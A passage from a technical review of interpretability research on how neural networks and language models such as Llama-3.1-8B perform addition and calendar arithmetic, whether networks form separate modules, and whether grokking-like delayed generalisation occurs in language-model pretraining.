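The networks learned addition twice, using nearly separate weights for the two sums. A network that computes both sums at once must learn addition twice, so Csordás and colleagues gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, and did the same in a second version of the LSTM experiment. The weights still overlapped very little.

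A search over masks can find a subnetwork that performs well even in a network with random weights, so mask results should be interpreted with some caution. Béna and Goodman checked for this and found that masks worked substantially better on their trained networks. If the search had found just one of many possible adding circuits, the inverted masks in the table, which remove that circuit, should also have left others intact. Instead, accuracy on the corresponding sum fell to between 2% and 21%.

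Csordás and colleagues think the networks failed to reuse an adder because of routing. To share an adder, a network would have to convert both pairs of numbers to the same form, send them through the same weights and direct each result to the right output. An ordinary network has to do all of this with the same weights that do the arithmetic. They also trained a network on a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They reset the first layer for each task so that it could undo the scrambling and the later layers could stay the same. The later layers still shared few weights across tasks until the network ran out of unused ones.

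Routing would also explain why the transformer of Exoo and colleagues reused its addition circuit for numbers and letters, since attention had already brought the values to the same place. Researchers have also found shared adding neurons in the large language model Llama. The failure to reuse an adder is therefore a finding about particular designs and probably shouldn't be extended to transformers.

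### Removing what the network doesn't need

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, tried to uncover the parts without knowing the sub-tasks beforehand. They first showed that ordinary training wasn't enough to separate the parts reliably. Their test task had four inputs and four outputs. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. For each input and output, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along every path between them and added up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, this total was clearly lower for unrelated inputs and outputs than for related ones. With two or three hidden layers, they found no significant difference.

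These networks answered perfectly, so the unwanted paths must have cancelled out or been too weak to change an answer. The test therefore examines a network's connections, and a network can fail it even when irrelevant inputs don't affect its outputs.

To fix this, they pruned the network. They removed the hidden neurons that mattered least to the loss, retrained the network, and repeated this until accuracy could no longer recover. Then they did the same with the smallest individual weights. Finally, they grouped the surviving neurons by which later neurons they could reach.

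In one experiment, pruning was applied to networks that name both digits in a pair of MNIST images, with ten outputs for each digit. Across three widths, three depths and four seeds, 33 of the 36 networks split into two completely separate parts, one for each digit. But the task doesn't require combining the digits. Two unconnected networks could solve it perfectly, so pruning only had to remove connections that served no purpose.

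A second task did combine the digits. They ran from 0 to 7, each written as three bits, and the network had to compute three logical functions of those bits. Pruning usually recovered the three parts that produced the outputs. It recovered the two parts that read the digits in deeper networks but not in shallower ones, and it rarely separated the neurons in the middle layers into parts at any depth. Patil and colleagues suggest that even their deepest networks may have been too shallow, although all of them reached 98% accuracy. On a purely logical task with five levels, networks with too few layers merged the later steps into one part. Someone using the method on an unfamiliar task wouldn't know how many layers to give the network.

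Adding two digits is more like the second task, since the answer depends on both digits. The 33 successes are therefore weak evidence that pruning would find a separate part for each digit in a network trained on sums.

Other researchers are more optimistic that ordinary training can produce specialised parts. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that dividing neurons into groups can reveal local specialisation, even in networks that nobody trained to have separate parts. The disagreement is partly about what counts as specialisation. That paper treats it as a matter of degree and looks for groups associated with any sub-task a person could understand, while Patil and colleagues wanted the wiring to match sub-tasks they had chosen themselves.

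### Changing the goal during training

Another idea, from biology, is that when the environment keeps changing in one respect at a time, an organism with separate parts can adapt by changing only one of them. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon reported that small networks evolved separate parts when the goal kept switching between two combinations of the same sub-tasks. A group that tried to reproduce this in 2022, with a somewhat different selection procedure, got networks without separate parts whether or not the goal changed.

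The group suspected that switching between the same two goals might reward networks tuned to that particular switch. In a list of ten proposed experiments, they suggested changing the goal at random instead. One proposal was to train an image network on pairs of MNIST digits, x and y, and replace the target x + y with ax + by, choosing new values of a and b from time to time. The network would never see a or b, so it could detect a change only through its errors. A network with separate parts for reading the digits would need to adjust only its last step.

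A reader tried a small version and posted the results in the comments. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the networks' second-to-last layer had only two neurons. One set of networks trained on x + y for 100 passes through the data. The other trained on ax + by, where a and b were nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every ten passes, and returned to x + y for the last ten. To measure separation, the reader replaced one digit, kept the other and recorded how much the network's activity changed relative to its overall size. If each digit has its own part of the network, much of the activity should stay the same.

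The average was about 0.68 ± 0.02 for the fixed goal, over four seeds, and about 0.55 ± 0.05 for the changing goal, over roughly four runs, a drop of about 20%. One or two networks with a changing goal failed to learn anything. The reader concluded that changing the goal had some effect, but couldn't say whether 20% was a lot and wasn't satisfied with the measure.

The doubts are justified because a network whose activity varies less from one image to the next would also score lower, whether or not it had separate parts. Even a real difference has a simpler explanation. A network that always predicts x + y can store just the sum in its second-to-last layer, but one that follows changes in a and b by adjusting only its output weights needs x and y there as two separate numbers. The changing goal may therefore have kept the digits separate in the last layers without giving either digit its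 own part earlier on.

### When the division has to be exact

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) study this question theoretically in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*. They use linear networks, which have no cut-offs or other non-linear steps, because this lets them calculate the whole course of training. Each example in their datasets has a few features that it shares with other examples and a marker unique to it. The network has to predict some of the shared features and identify the individual example.

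Three two-valued features give eight possible examples. A network that predicts shared features using only shared features can learn the rule from any three linearly independent examples, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Three random examples meet this condition 57% of the time, and four random examples include three that do 91% of the time. A network that also relies on the individual markers must be trained on all eight.

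Jarvis and colleagues prove that, for any dataset in this family, an ordinary network never learns to use only the shared features. The shared features and the markers are correlated in the training data, and gradient descent learns them together. Separating the hidden layers by output helps only partly. The network learns the rule cleanly only if its designers separate both the inputs and the outputs exactly into shared features and markers. This standard is strict, because any influence of the markers on the shared outputs, however small, counts as failure.

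Jarvis and colleagues trained networks on images of three MNIST digits side by side, which form a number from 0 to 999. Each network had to name each digit and pick the whole number from 1,000 classes. In a single network, the error on the separate digits could fall only as the error on the whole number fell, and neither output did well on new images. When they split the network into two streams of half the size, one for each kind of label, the stream that named the digits reached almost zero error on new images.

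This split was between two kinds of label. Both streams received all three digits, and the stream that identified them had to identify all three, so the experiment doesn't test whether any part would specialise in a single digit. It does suggest that a part specialises more easily if it has nothing else to learn.

### Training networks to separate

Researchers can also reward separation directly. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divide each layer's neurons into clusters and define clusterability as the sum of squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights. If all the connections in the four-neuron example above had the same weight, its clusterability would be 0.8.

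With two clusters, a random division scores about 0.5. In a network trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a clustering algorithm found a division that scored only 0.6. For equal clusters, a score of 0.6 corresponds to a Q of roughly 0.1. This is far below the level at which Béna and Goodman began to see specialisation, though the two networks are very different.

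Golechha and colleagues then fixed the clusters in advance and added a term to the loss that rewards clusterability. On CIFAR-10 they used four clusters and tested each by switching it off and, separately, by switching off all the others. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another for deer. Clusters also specialised by label on single MNIST digits. In both cases the clusters divided up the possible answers rather than the steps that lead to an answer.

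Golechha and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, following the set-up of Nanda and colleagues but with more training data. It solved the task with every component completely separated into clusters. The strengths of the frequencies in its embeddings resembled those Nanda and colleagues had found, so they infer that it had learned the same algorithm. That is plausible, but networks with similar embeddings can use different algorithms, and the embeddings don't show what each cluster does. Since the rotation method combines several frequencies, each cluster could handle a few of them. Every cluster would then process both numbers, and neither number would have its own part of the network, even though the clusters are completely separate.

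## Whether language models add the same way

The networks described so far learned arithmetic from examples that researchers had prepared. A pretrained language model learns it as a side effect of predicting the next word in large amounts of text, without being told that the months repeat after twelve. In a small network trained on sums modulo 113, the numbers lie on circles that close after 113 steps. This suggests that a language model should find the month six months after August by moving six steps around a circle of twelve.

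Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion weights. The model represents the months on a circle but doesn't use that circle to add. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with features suited to decimal numbers, then converts 14 to February. The work builds on about two years of research into how language models represent days, months and numbers.

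### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such structure with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many patterns, only a few of them active at a time. They grouped the patterns that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2, three separate groups placed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century on circles, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

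They then asked three models questions such as which day is two days from Monday:

| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Random guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles and still does no better than guessing, so a circle doesn't by itself enable a model to add.

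In the two better models, Engels and colleagues intervened at the token that names the day or month. They moved the activity to another day or month's position on the circle and replaced everything else at that token with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the token's entire activity did. Later parts of these models therefore read the day or month from the circle. But the intervention only changes the day or month in the question, so it doesn't show how the model does the addition. If the day is changed to Thursday, a model that correctly adds two days will answer Saturday whether it calculates the sum or looks it up in a table.

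It is also unclear whether points between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle tracks time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the weekday about as far as clock times did. The researchers also shifted the model's activity partway towards the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This hardly changed the predicted hour, but an equally large shift off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

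Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that lie in a circle, which makes the circle look less like a continuous scale. The model could still add by rotation, since that needs only the points for whole days.

### Numbers in base 10

Ordinary numbers have no fixed modulus, so their Fourier features are easier to describe by period, the number of steps after which a feature repeats. A feature with period 10 depends only on the last digit, and one with period 2 depends only on whether the number is odd.

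In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. When they read a provisional answer from each layer, the answers between layers 20 and 30 were rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct sum.

The group looked at which answers each layer's attention step and block of neurons favoured. For 15 + 93, most neuron blocks favoured numbers near 108, while nearly all the attention steps favoured every number with the same remainder as 108 for some divisor. Across all the test questions, the strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which are frequencies 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the last-digit table. Filtering the slow waves out of the attention steps, or the fast ones out of the neuron blocks,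 did no harm. The neuron blocks therefore seem to estimate the size of the sum, and the attention steps seem to find its remainders.

Computing the approximate sum and the last digit separately avoids the need to carry. Suppose a model estimates that a sum is within 4 of 105 and computes that its last digit is 8. Only 108 fits, so the model doesn't need to determine whether the units produced a carry.

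Pretraining seems to matter for this method. Zhou and colleagues report that the same network used only the slow waves and was less accurate when trained on the sums from scratch, but reached perfect accuracy when given a pretrained model's embeddings. Small networks trained on remainders develop waves without pretraining, probably because estimating the size of a sum doesn't help them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division when they traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and together they produced 95. The second path used features that respond to particular pairs of final digits, so these features are more like cells of the last-digit table than a rotation. When asked how it got the answer, Claude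 described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers traced a more readable substitute for the model, so they may have missed part of the computation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the boldest claim for a link between language models and small networks. They conclude that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as generalised helices, which combine a straight line for size with circles of several periods, and add them with the clock algorithm. They conjecture that the circles improve accuracy, because in preliminary tests the straight line in GPT-J was too noisy for precise addition. Feucht and colleagues object that such work focuses on the geometry and doesn't show how the model computes with it. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms gives some reason for the same caution.

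### Digits or waves

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) began by examining errors in addition. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, it was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one incorrect digit.

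Probes trained to place each digit of a number on a circle of ten positions recovered all the digits of unseen numbers 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, the rate rarely exceeded 20%, and a single circle for the whole number gave the right value less than 1% of the time. Base 10 worked better than most other bases even though Llama has one token for each number from 0 to 999, so its input doesn't split a number like 375 into digits.

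To test whether Llama uses these circles, they gave it questions such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10. Flipping the tens digit of 375, for example, should produce 325. This gave the exact intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close result, such as a digit off by one, in about half. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circles clearly influence the answer. The low success rate suggests that Llama also stores the number in some other form, or that some of the information had already moved on before the layer where they intervened.

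Digit circles and waves are hard to tell apart. On a wave of period 100, each number sits 3.6 degrees after the one before, so the numbers from 40 to 49 span about 32 degrees. After a suitable fixed rotation, all ten lie within about 16 degrees of the digit circle's position for 4, while the positions for 3 and 5 are 36 degrees away from it. A clean wave of period 100 would therefore pass Levy and Geva's probe test for the tens digit. Their error pattern also fits both accounts, because a model that gets the small circles right but misjudges the number's size gives an answer that is wrong by an exact multiple of 10.

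Baeumel and colleagues (2025) extended the digit account from how models represent numbers to how they compute with them. They report separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, both in models that read numbers digit by digit and in models that read them whole. Their interventions mainly changed the targeted digit of the answer. Wave-like representations of numbers are also well documented. Feucht and colleagues list periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 from earlier studies, including a 2026 paper by Fu and colleagues on how different language models come to represent numbers similarly.

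### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for every combination of a starting month and an offset of one to 24 months, and posed similar questions about weekdays and hours. They also included plain sums of two numbers up to 100, which the model got right 97% of the time. On the cyclic questions, accuracy depended heavily on whether the answer passed the end of the cycle:

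| Task | Answer within the first cycle | Answer past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

A model that adds months by rotating around a circle should do as well on "two months after December" as on "two months after March". Llama does worse on questions that go past the end of the year, which is a first hint that it adds differently. However, those questions also tend to have larger offsets, which may be harder for other reasons.

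To find where the addition happens, they looked at the last token of each question, where the model's activity in each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. They searched this list for a subspace of at most 16 directions that carries only one part of the problem. They trained the directions so that copying their content from one question into another would change only that part. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December, which is two months after October. They then tested the copying on pairs of questions they hadn't used in the search.

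Just before the neuron block of layer 18, copying worked for the starting month in 93% of cases and for the offset in 98%. Just after that block, copying largely stopped working for the starting month, but now worked for the answer in 85% of cases. Weekdays and hours showed the same change at the same place, with higher rates for the answer. Plain addition did too, although the search separated its two inputs only 62% to 64% of the time. The neurons of layer 18 therefore seem to combine the two inputs, whether the question is about months or numbers.

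Probes found the circle of months in most layers at the token for the starting month. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. These locations don't fit the idea that the model adds by rotating the circle.

### Swapping sums and months

The strongest evidence comes from copying activity between tasks. Feucht and colleagues copied the model's activity on "6 + 8 =" into its processing of a question about months. If layer 18 holds the number 14 in both cases, the model should answer February whatever the original question was. The model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, it did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly without the copied activity. Guessing would give the predicted answer 4% to 14% of the time.

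The researchers also ran the reverse test, copying the activity from "six months after August" into a plain sum. The model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Its answers matched the prediction more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but the activity copied from them produced different numbers. On a circle of twelve, 3 and 15 would be the same point, so the model can't be relying on such a circle alone at this stage.

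The copying also shows where some wrong answers come from. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, where the correct total is 30. For 63% of the questions it answered wrongly, copying into a plain sum revealed the correct total, so the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

These tests are more convincing than the subspace search because the search was never trained on pairs from different tasks. The copied part was also small, at most 32 of the 4,096 dimensions. But copying failed in up to 40% or 60% of cases, so some of what determines the answer must lie outside those dimensions.

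### Small circles and large ones

To see how layer 18 represents the total, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for Fourier features on plain sums only. Applied to the questions about months, weekdays and hours, the probes found circles with the same decimal periods. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the research, explains the method as several small additions in parallel, one for each circle. For 6 + 8, the circles give:

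| Period | 6 | 8 | Result | Totals up to 36 at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The largest total in the months task is 36, from 24 months after December. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 give only the last digit of the total, so for a total of 14 they leave April, February, December and October (4, 14, 24 and 34) as possible answers. To choose February, the model needs at least one larger circle or some other estimate of the total's size. Larger circles would also explain why it sometimes answered 114, because 14 and 114 lie at the same point on all five circles in the table. The evidence for larger circles in the months task is mixed, because the group used periods 20 and 50 when it intervened on months, but a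 caption in the paper's appendix reports substantial overlap with the months subspace only for periods up to 10.

That intervention was steering, which means pushing the activity towards a chosen value. For "four months after March", the total is 7, so the answer is July. Feucht and colleagues moved the point on every circle to the position for 6, which should have changed the model's answer to June. Averaged over all the questions, steering moved the answers to the intended months, hours and days. Feucht and colleagues had trained the probes only on plain sums, so this is good evidence that the cyclic tasks share features with addition.

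But steering worked only when Goodfire also enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, and even then it largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". The experiment shows that later layers respond to these directions when the signal is very strong, but not that the signal decides the answer at its natural strength. Goodfire acknowledges this in a footnote and calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

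### Twenty-eight neurons

The group then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to the subspace for the total. Using a cut-off that they chose by eye, they found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Of these, 16 also mattered for months and 15 for weekdays. They switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in the layer's neuron block, with these effects on accuracy (for offsets of up to one cycle):

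| Task | Intact | 28 switched off | Others switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of their layer's contribution, but accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other layers must also contribute. When only these 28 neurons were kept, most of the new addition errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off missed some neurons with long periods.

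Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the total at one of the six decimal periods, and its output goes to the circle with the same period. Two neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Switching off only those two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, so the model confused totals such as 13 and 14. For the other periods, each neuron's output points in its own direction on the circle, and the outputs add up to a vector that points roughly to the right remainder. Work by He and colleagues described something similar in small networks, where the outputs of many imprecise neurons combine to select the answer.

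Unlike the neurons in most of the small networks, each of Llama's neurons computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, after passing one through a smooth cut-off. The model can therefore directly do the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons had one sum that depended mainly on the starting hour and another that depended mainly on the offset. On plain addition, though, every neuron mixed the two inputs in both sums. How the neurons divide the work is therefore clear, but it doesn't neatly match either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

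### Gaps in the account

The step from 14 to February remains unexplained. Feucht and colleagues show that later layers make the conversion, but they don't analyse how. The model doesn't seem to be using a general ability to take remainders. When they asked Llama directly for sums modulo 7, 12 and 24, it did poorly, even on totals no larger than those in the calendar questions. Engels and colleagues had found the same in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On the month questions, accuracy fell from 68% for totals in the second cycle to 31% in the third. This looks more like a conversion learned for common cases than a general rule.

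The weekday results are also less tidy than the others. To predict what copying would do, the group had to count Monday as 5. Steering gave the most consistent results when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the model's behaviour and say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. Switching off the 28 neurons still hurt performance on weekdays, and that test doesn't depend on the numbering.

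Accuracy also depended heavily on wording. The model got 81% of the month questions right in their standard form but only 19% when the question asked when a pregnant woman would give birth. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy for every wording tested. The study covers only questions that count forwards and only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by the standards of late 2026. Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that other models work the same way.

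### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama, a sparse set of about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers was enough to produce correct answers.

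Nikankin and colleagues then recorded which questions made each of these neurons respond. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when both numbers were odd. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule like these. Many of these rules each add a little to the score of 158 when the question is 226 − 68, and together they give it the highest score. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

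The researchers' interventions support this explanation. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions to which that type's rule applied, and by less on other questions. Switching off the neurons whose rules matched a given question also lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

Much of the conflict is over how to describe what neurons do. A neuron that responds to every even number is a heuristic in one account and a Fourier feature of period 2 in the other. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 helps to estimate the size of the answer, as the slow waves do in GPT-2-XL. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of a larger mechanism. Their classification is fairly permissive, since a neuron counts as a heuristic if its responses overlap enough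 with any one of several kinds of rule, and they acknowledge that people chose those kinds.

Researchers disagree about how orderly the model's addition is overall. If the model ran one algorithm, its parts should cover every sum equally well. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that failed to respond to some of the questions their rule should cover. Wrong answers tended to occur because the matching neurons together gave the right number too little support, not because fewer rules applied. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation served only that operation. Feucht and colleagues studied only the addition step in one layer and found it fairly orderly. Both can be right if the model has a compact adding step and many looser rules that refine its result. The accuracy that remains without the 28 neurons fits this reading.

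### What carried over from the small tasks

The components found in small networks were a good guide to those in language models. Researchers looked for periodic features in language models partly because small networks had them, and they found circular representations that affect the answer and neurons that each respond with a single period. Interventions support both findings, although steering provides weaker evidence than copying activations or switching off neurons.

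Small networks were a misleading guide to the modulus a language model would use. Their training data contained only one way of counting, so the modulus they learned was bound to match the task's. Language models train on text full of decimal numbers, and Levy and Geva suggest that this frequent use of digits biases them towards base 10. A model that can already add in base 10 can answer calendar questions by learning only to convert months into numbers and back. Goodfire similarly argues that a limited number of weights favours reusing what the model has already learned. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group tested its own by changing the training text.

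The decimal periods also sort numbers into exact cosets, such as odd and even, which a small network with a prime modulus can't use.

The single clean algorithm found in small networks did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B. Nanda and colleagues could describe nearly everything their small network did, but the best account of Llama-3.1-8B covers only most of one layer's contribution to addition and does not explain how the model converts the sum to a month. The model does not add months by rotating around the circle in which it represents them, although that was a reasonable expectation given how small networks add.

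## Delayed generalisation in language-model training

A small network can fit its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones. If language models do the same, a developer who tests a half-trained model could miss an ability that appears soon afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as a reason that tests of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) offer limited assurance about the finished model.

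Researchers have found delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining, but only by changing the definition of grokking. The closest match to the original grokking curve comes from a small model trained repeatedly on the same few thousand facts, which is not how language models normally learn.

### Why the definition has to change

Power and colleagues trained a network on a single skill, using a fixed training set that it saw many times and a test set from the same task. Language-model pretraining has none of these features. The model is trained on most of its text about once, so it can't fit a document through repetition. Its loss on a document may even be low before it trains on that document, because of what it learned from other text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, point out that earlier work might have called this low initial loss generalisation.

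Language-model training also has no natural test split. The model is trained to predict the next token, but people judge it on whether it solves maths problems or writes working code. It is hard to know which test questions resemble something in the training text.

The overall loss averages over many skills, so a smooth loss curve can hide sudden learning of a single skill. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose losses changed together during training. In both synthetic arithmetic and English text, they found abrupt improvements in some groups that weren't visible in the overall loss.

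### Routing in a model with 7 billion weights

Li and colleagues studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers took 10,000 texts from the model's training data for each of four domains (maths, code, common sense and chemistry).

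They counted a text as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each domain, so that 20% to 25% of the texts qualified before the last checkpoint. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on standard benchmarks. In this setup, grokking means that benchmark accuracy starts to climb well after the loss on related texts has levelled off.

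In all four domains, accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many texts, and maths and code required more texts than the other two. Li and colleagues then grouped the texts by when the model memorised them and the test questions by when it began to answer them reliably, and paired the text and question groups with the most similar content. In the four maths pairs they plot, accuracy jumped after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

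The criterion for counting a text as "memorised" is loose, and it picks out texts on which the model has stopped improving. In a robustness check on the chemistry texts, the loss threshold ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. With natural logarithms, these losses mean that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 22% and 14% respectively. A model that had fully memorised a text would give it a probability near 100%.

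Grouping the questions also creates part of the jump. If a group contains only questions that the model starts to answer reliably at a certain checkpoint, the model's accuracy on that group has to rise sharply there. The grouping doesn't explain why the rise comes after the loss levels off, but solving a maths problem is a different task from predicting a maths text and may take longer to learn. I would call this a loose analogue of grokking.

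The study's more original part is its measure of what changes inside the model. For each text, Li and colleagues listed the experts that the router weighted most heavily in each layer and joined the lists into a pathway. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The distance between texts in the same domain kept falling after the loss had levelled off, so the model was processing related texts in increasingly similar ways. The distance between maths texts and code texts did not fall steadily, which suggests that the change was not just a general shift in how the router uses the experts.

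Pathway distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, depending on the domain. A second measure, how smoothly the choice of experts changes from one layer to the next, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with accuracy. The training loss had correlations of −0.07 to 0.79.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper's rank correlations take values consistent with only four to six checkpoints, and over so few points, any two quantities that drift steadily in one direction will correlate almost perfectly. The figures also include only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so they can't show that routing predicts a rise in advance.

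Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay. Li and colleagues have a partial answer from a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million weights, which they trained and then tested without fine-tuning. They again found that routing tracked accuracy.

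### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues used BLiMP because they wanted something closer to a real test split. BLiMP is a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

From each pair they extracted the shortest phrases that contain the contrast and its context, here "Paula references" and "Paula reference". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the model's first 2,000 steps, and as unexposed otherwise. The delay is the number of steps between the model reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed ones.

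Their main model had 60 million weights, and they trained it with three seeds on about 200 million tokens, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps:

| Phenomenon | Example of the contrast | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Delay in each run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | this sketch / this sketches | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | Paula references / Paula reference | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
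| Subject and verb, set 2 | students perform / student perform | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went / gone bad | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| "There" with raising verbs | there is soon to / willing to be | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | – | 883 / 117 | 0, 0, 0 |

BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs. Muckatira and colleagues left out sets that the model learned too early or not well enough, and sets for which they couldn't find suitable phrases or enough exposed pairs. Of the six that remained, five showed a delay. They dropped the sixth, the last in the table, from the main analysis because it showed no delay. For the other five, random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays. Models with 35 and 130 million weights also generally learned the exposed pairs first.

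The random splits show that the delay is related to which phrases occur in the text, but not that reading those phrases caused it. Phrases that appear word for word in web text tend to consist of common words, which a model learns sooner. Exposure is also counted over the whole 2,000 steps, so the model may have reached 80% on the exposed pairs before it had read some of their phrases. Muckatira and colleagues state that an unexposed pair can still involve a familiar grammatical rule.

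This is a closer analogue than the OLMoE study, because it compares similar test items that differ in exposure. But accuracy on the exposed pairs and accuracy on the others both rise early in training, a few hundred steps apart, which is a far shorter delay than Power and colleagues saw.

The model became much better at predicting the unexposed phrases, mostly during the delay. For most of the phenomena, the difference between its activity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences became a better guide to which sentences were grammatical. A few attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, also began to link the critical word to the word that determines its form. Different heads did this for different phenomena. For "this sketch", one head's weight on the link between the two words rose by 0.81, out of a maximum of 1.

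However, the attention comparison starts at step 100, when the model had barely learned anything. The model's overall training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600, so much inside the model must have changed. It is hard to say how much of that change is related to the delay.

### Adding facts until the curve appears

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, arranged the training data so that grokking would occur. Their questions require two or more facts. To work out when Obama's wife was born, for example, a model must combine the fact that Michelle is Obama's wife with the fact that Michelle was born in 1964.

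They expected grokking to depend on the ratio of these inferred facts to single facts in the training data. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2024) had found that slow generalisation needs a ratio of about 3.6. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the ratio is about 0.5. Abramov and colleagues used a language model to write more facts and questions, some of them factually wrong:

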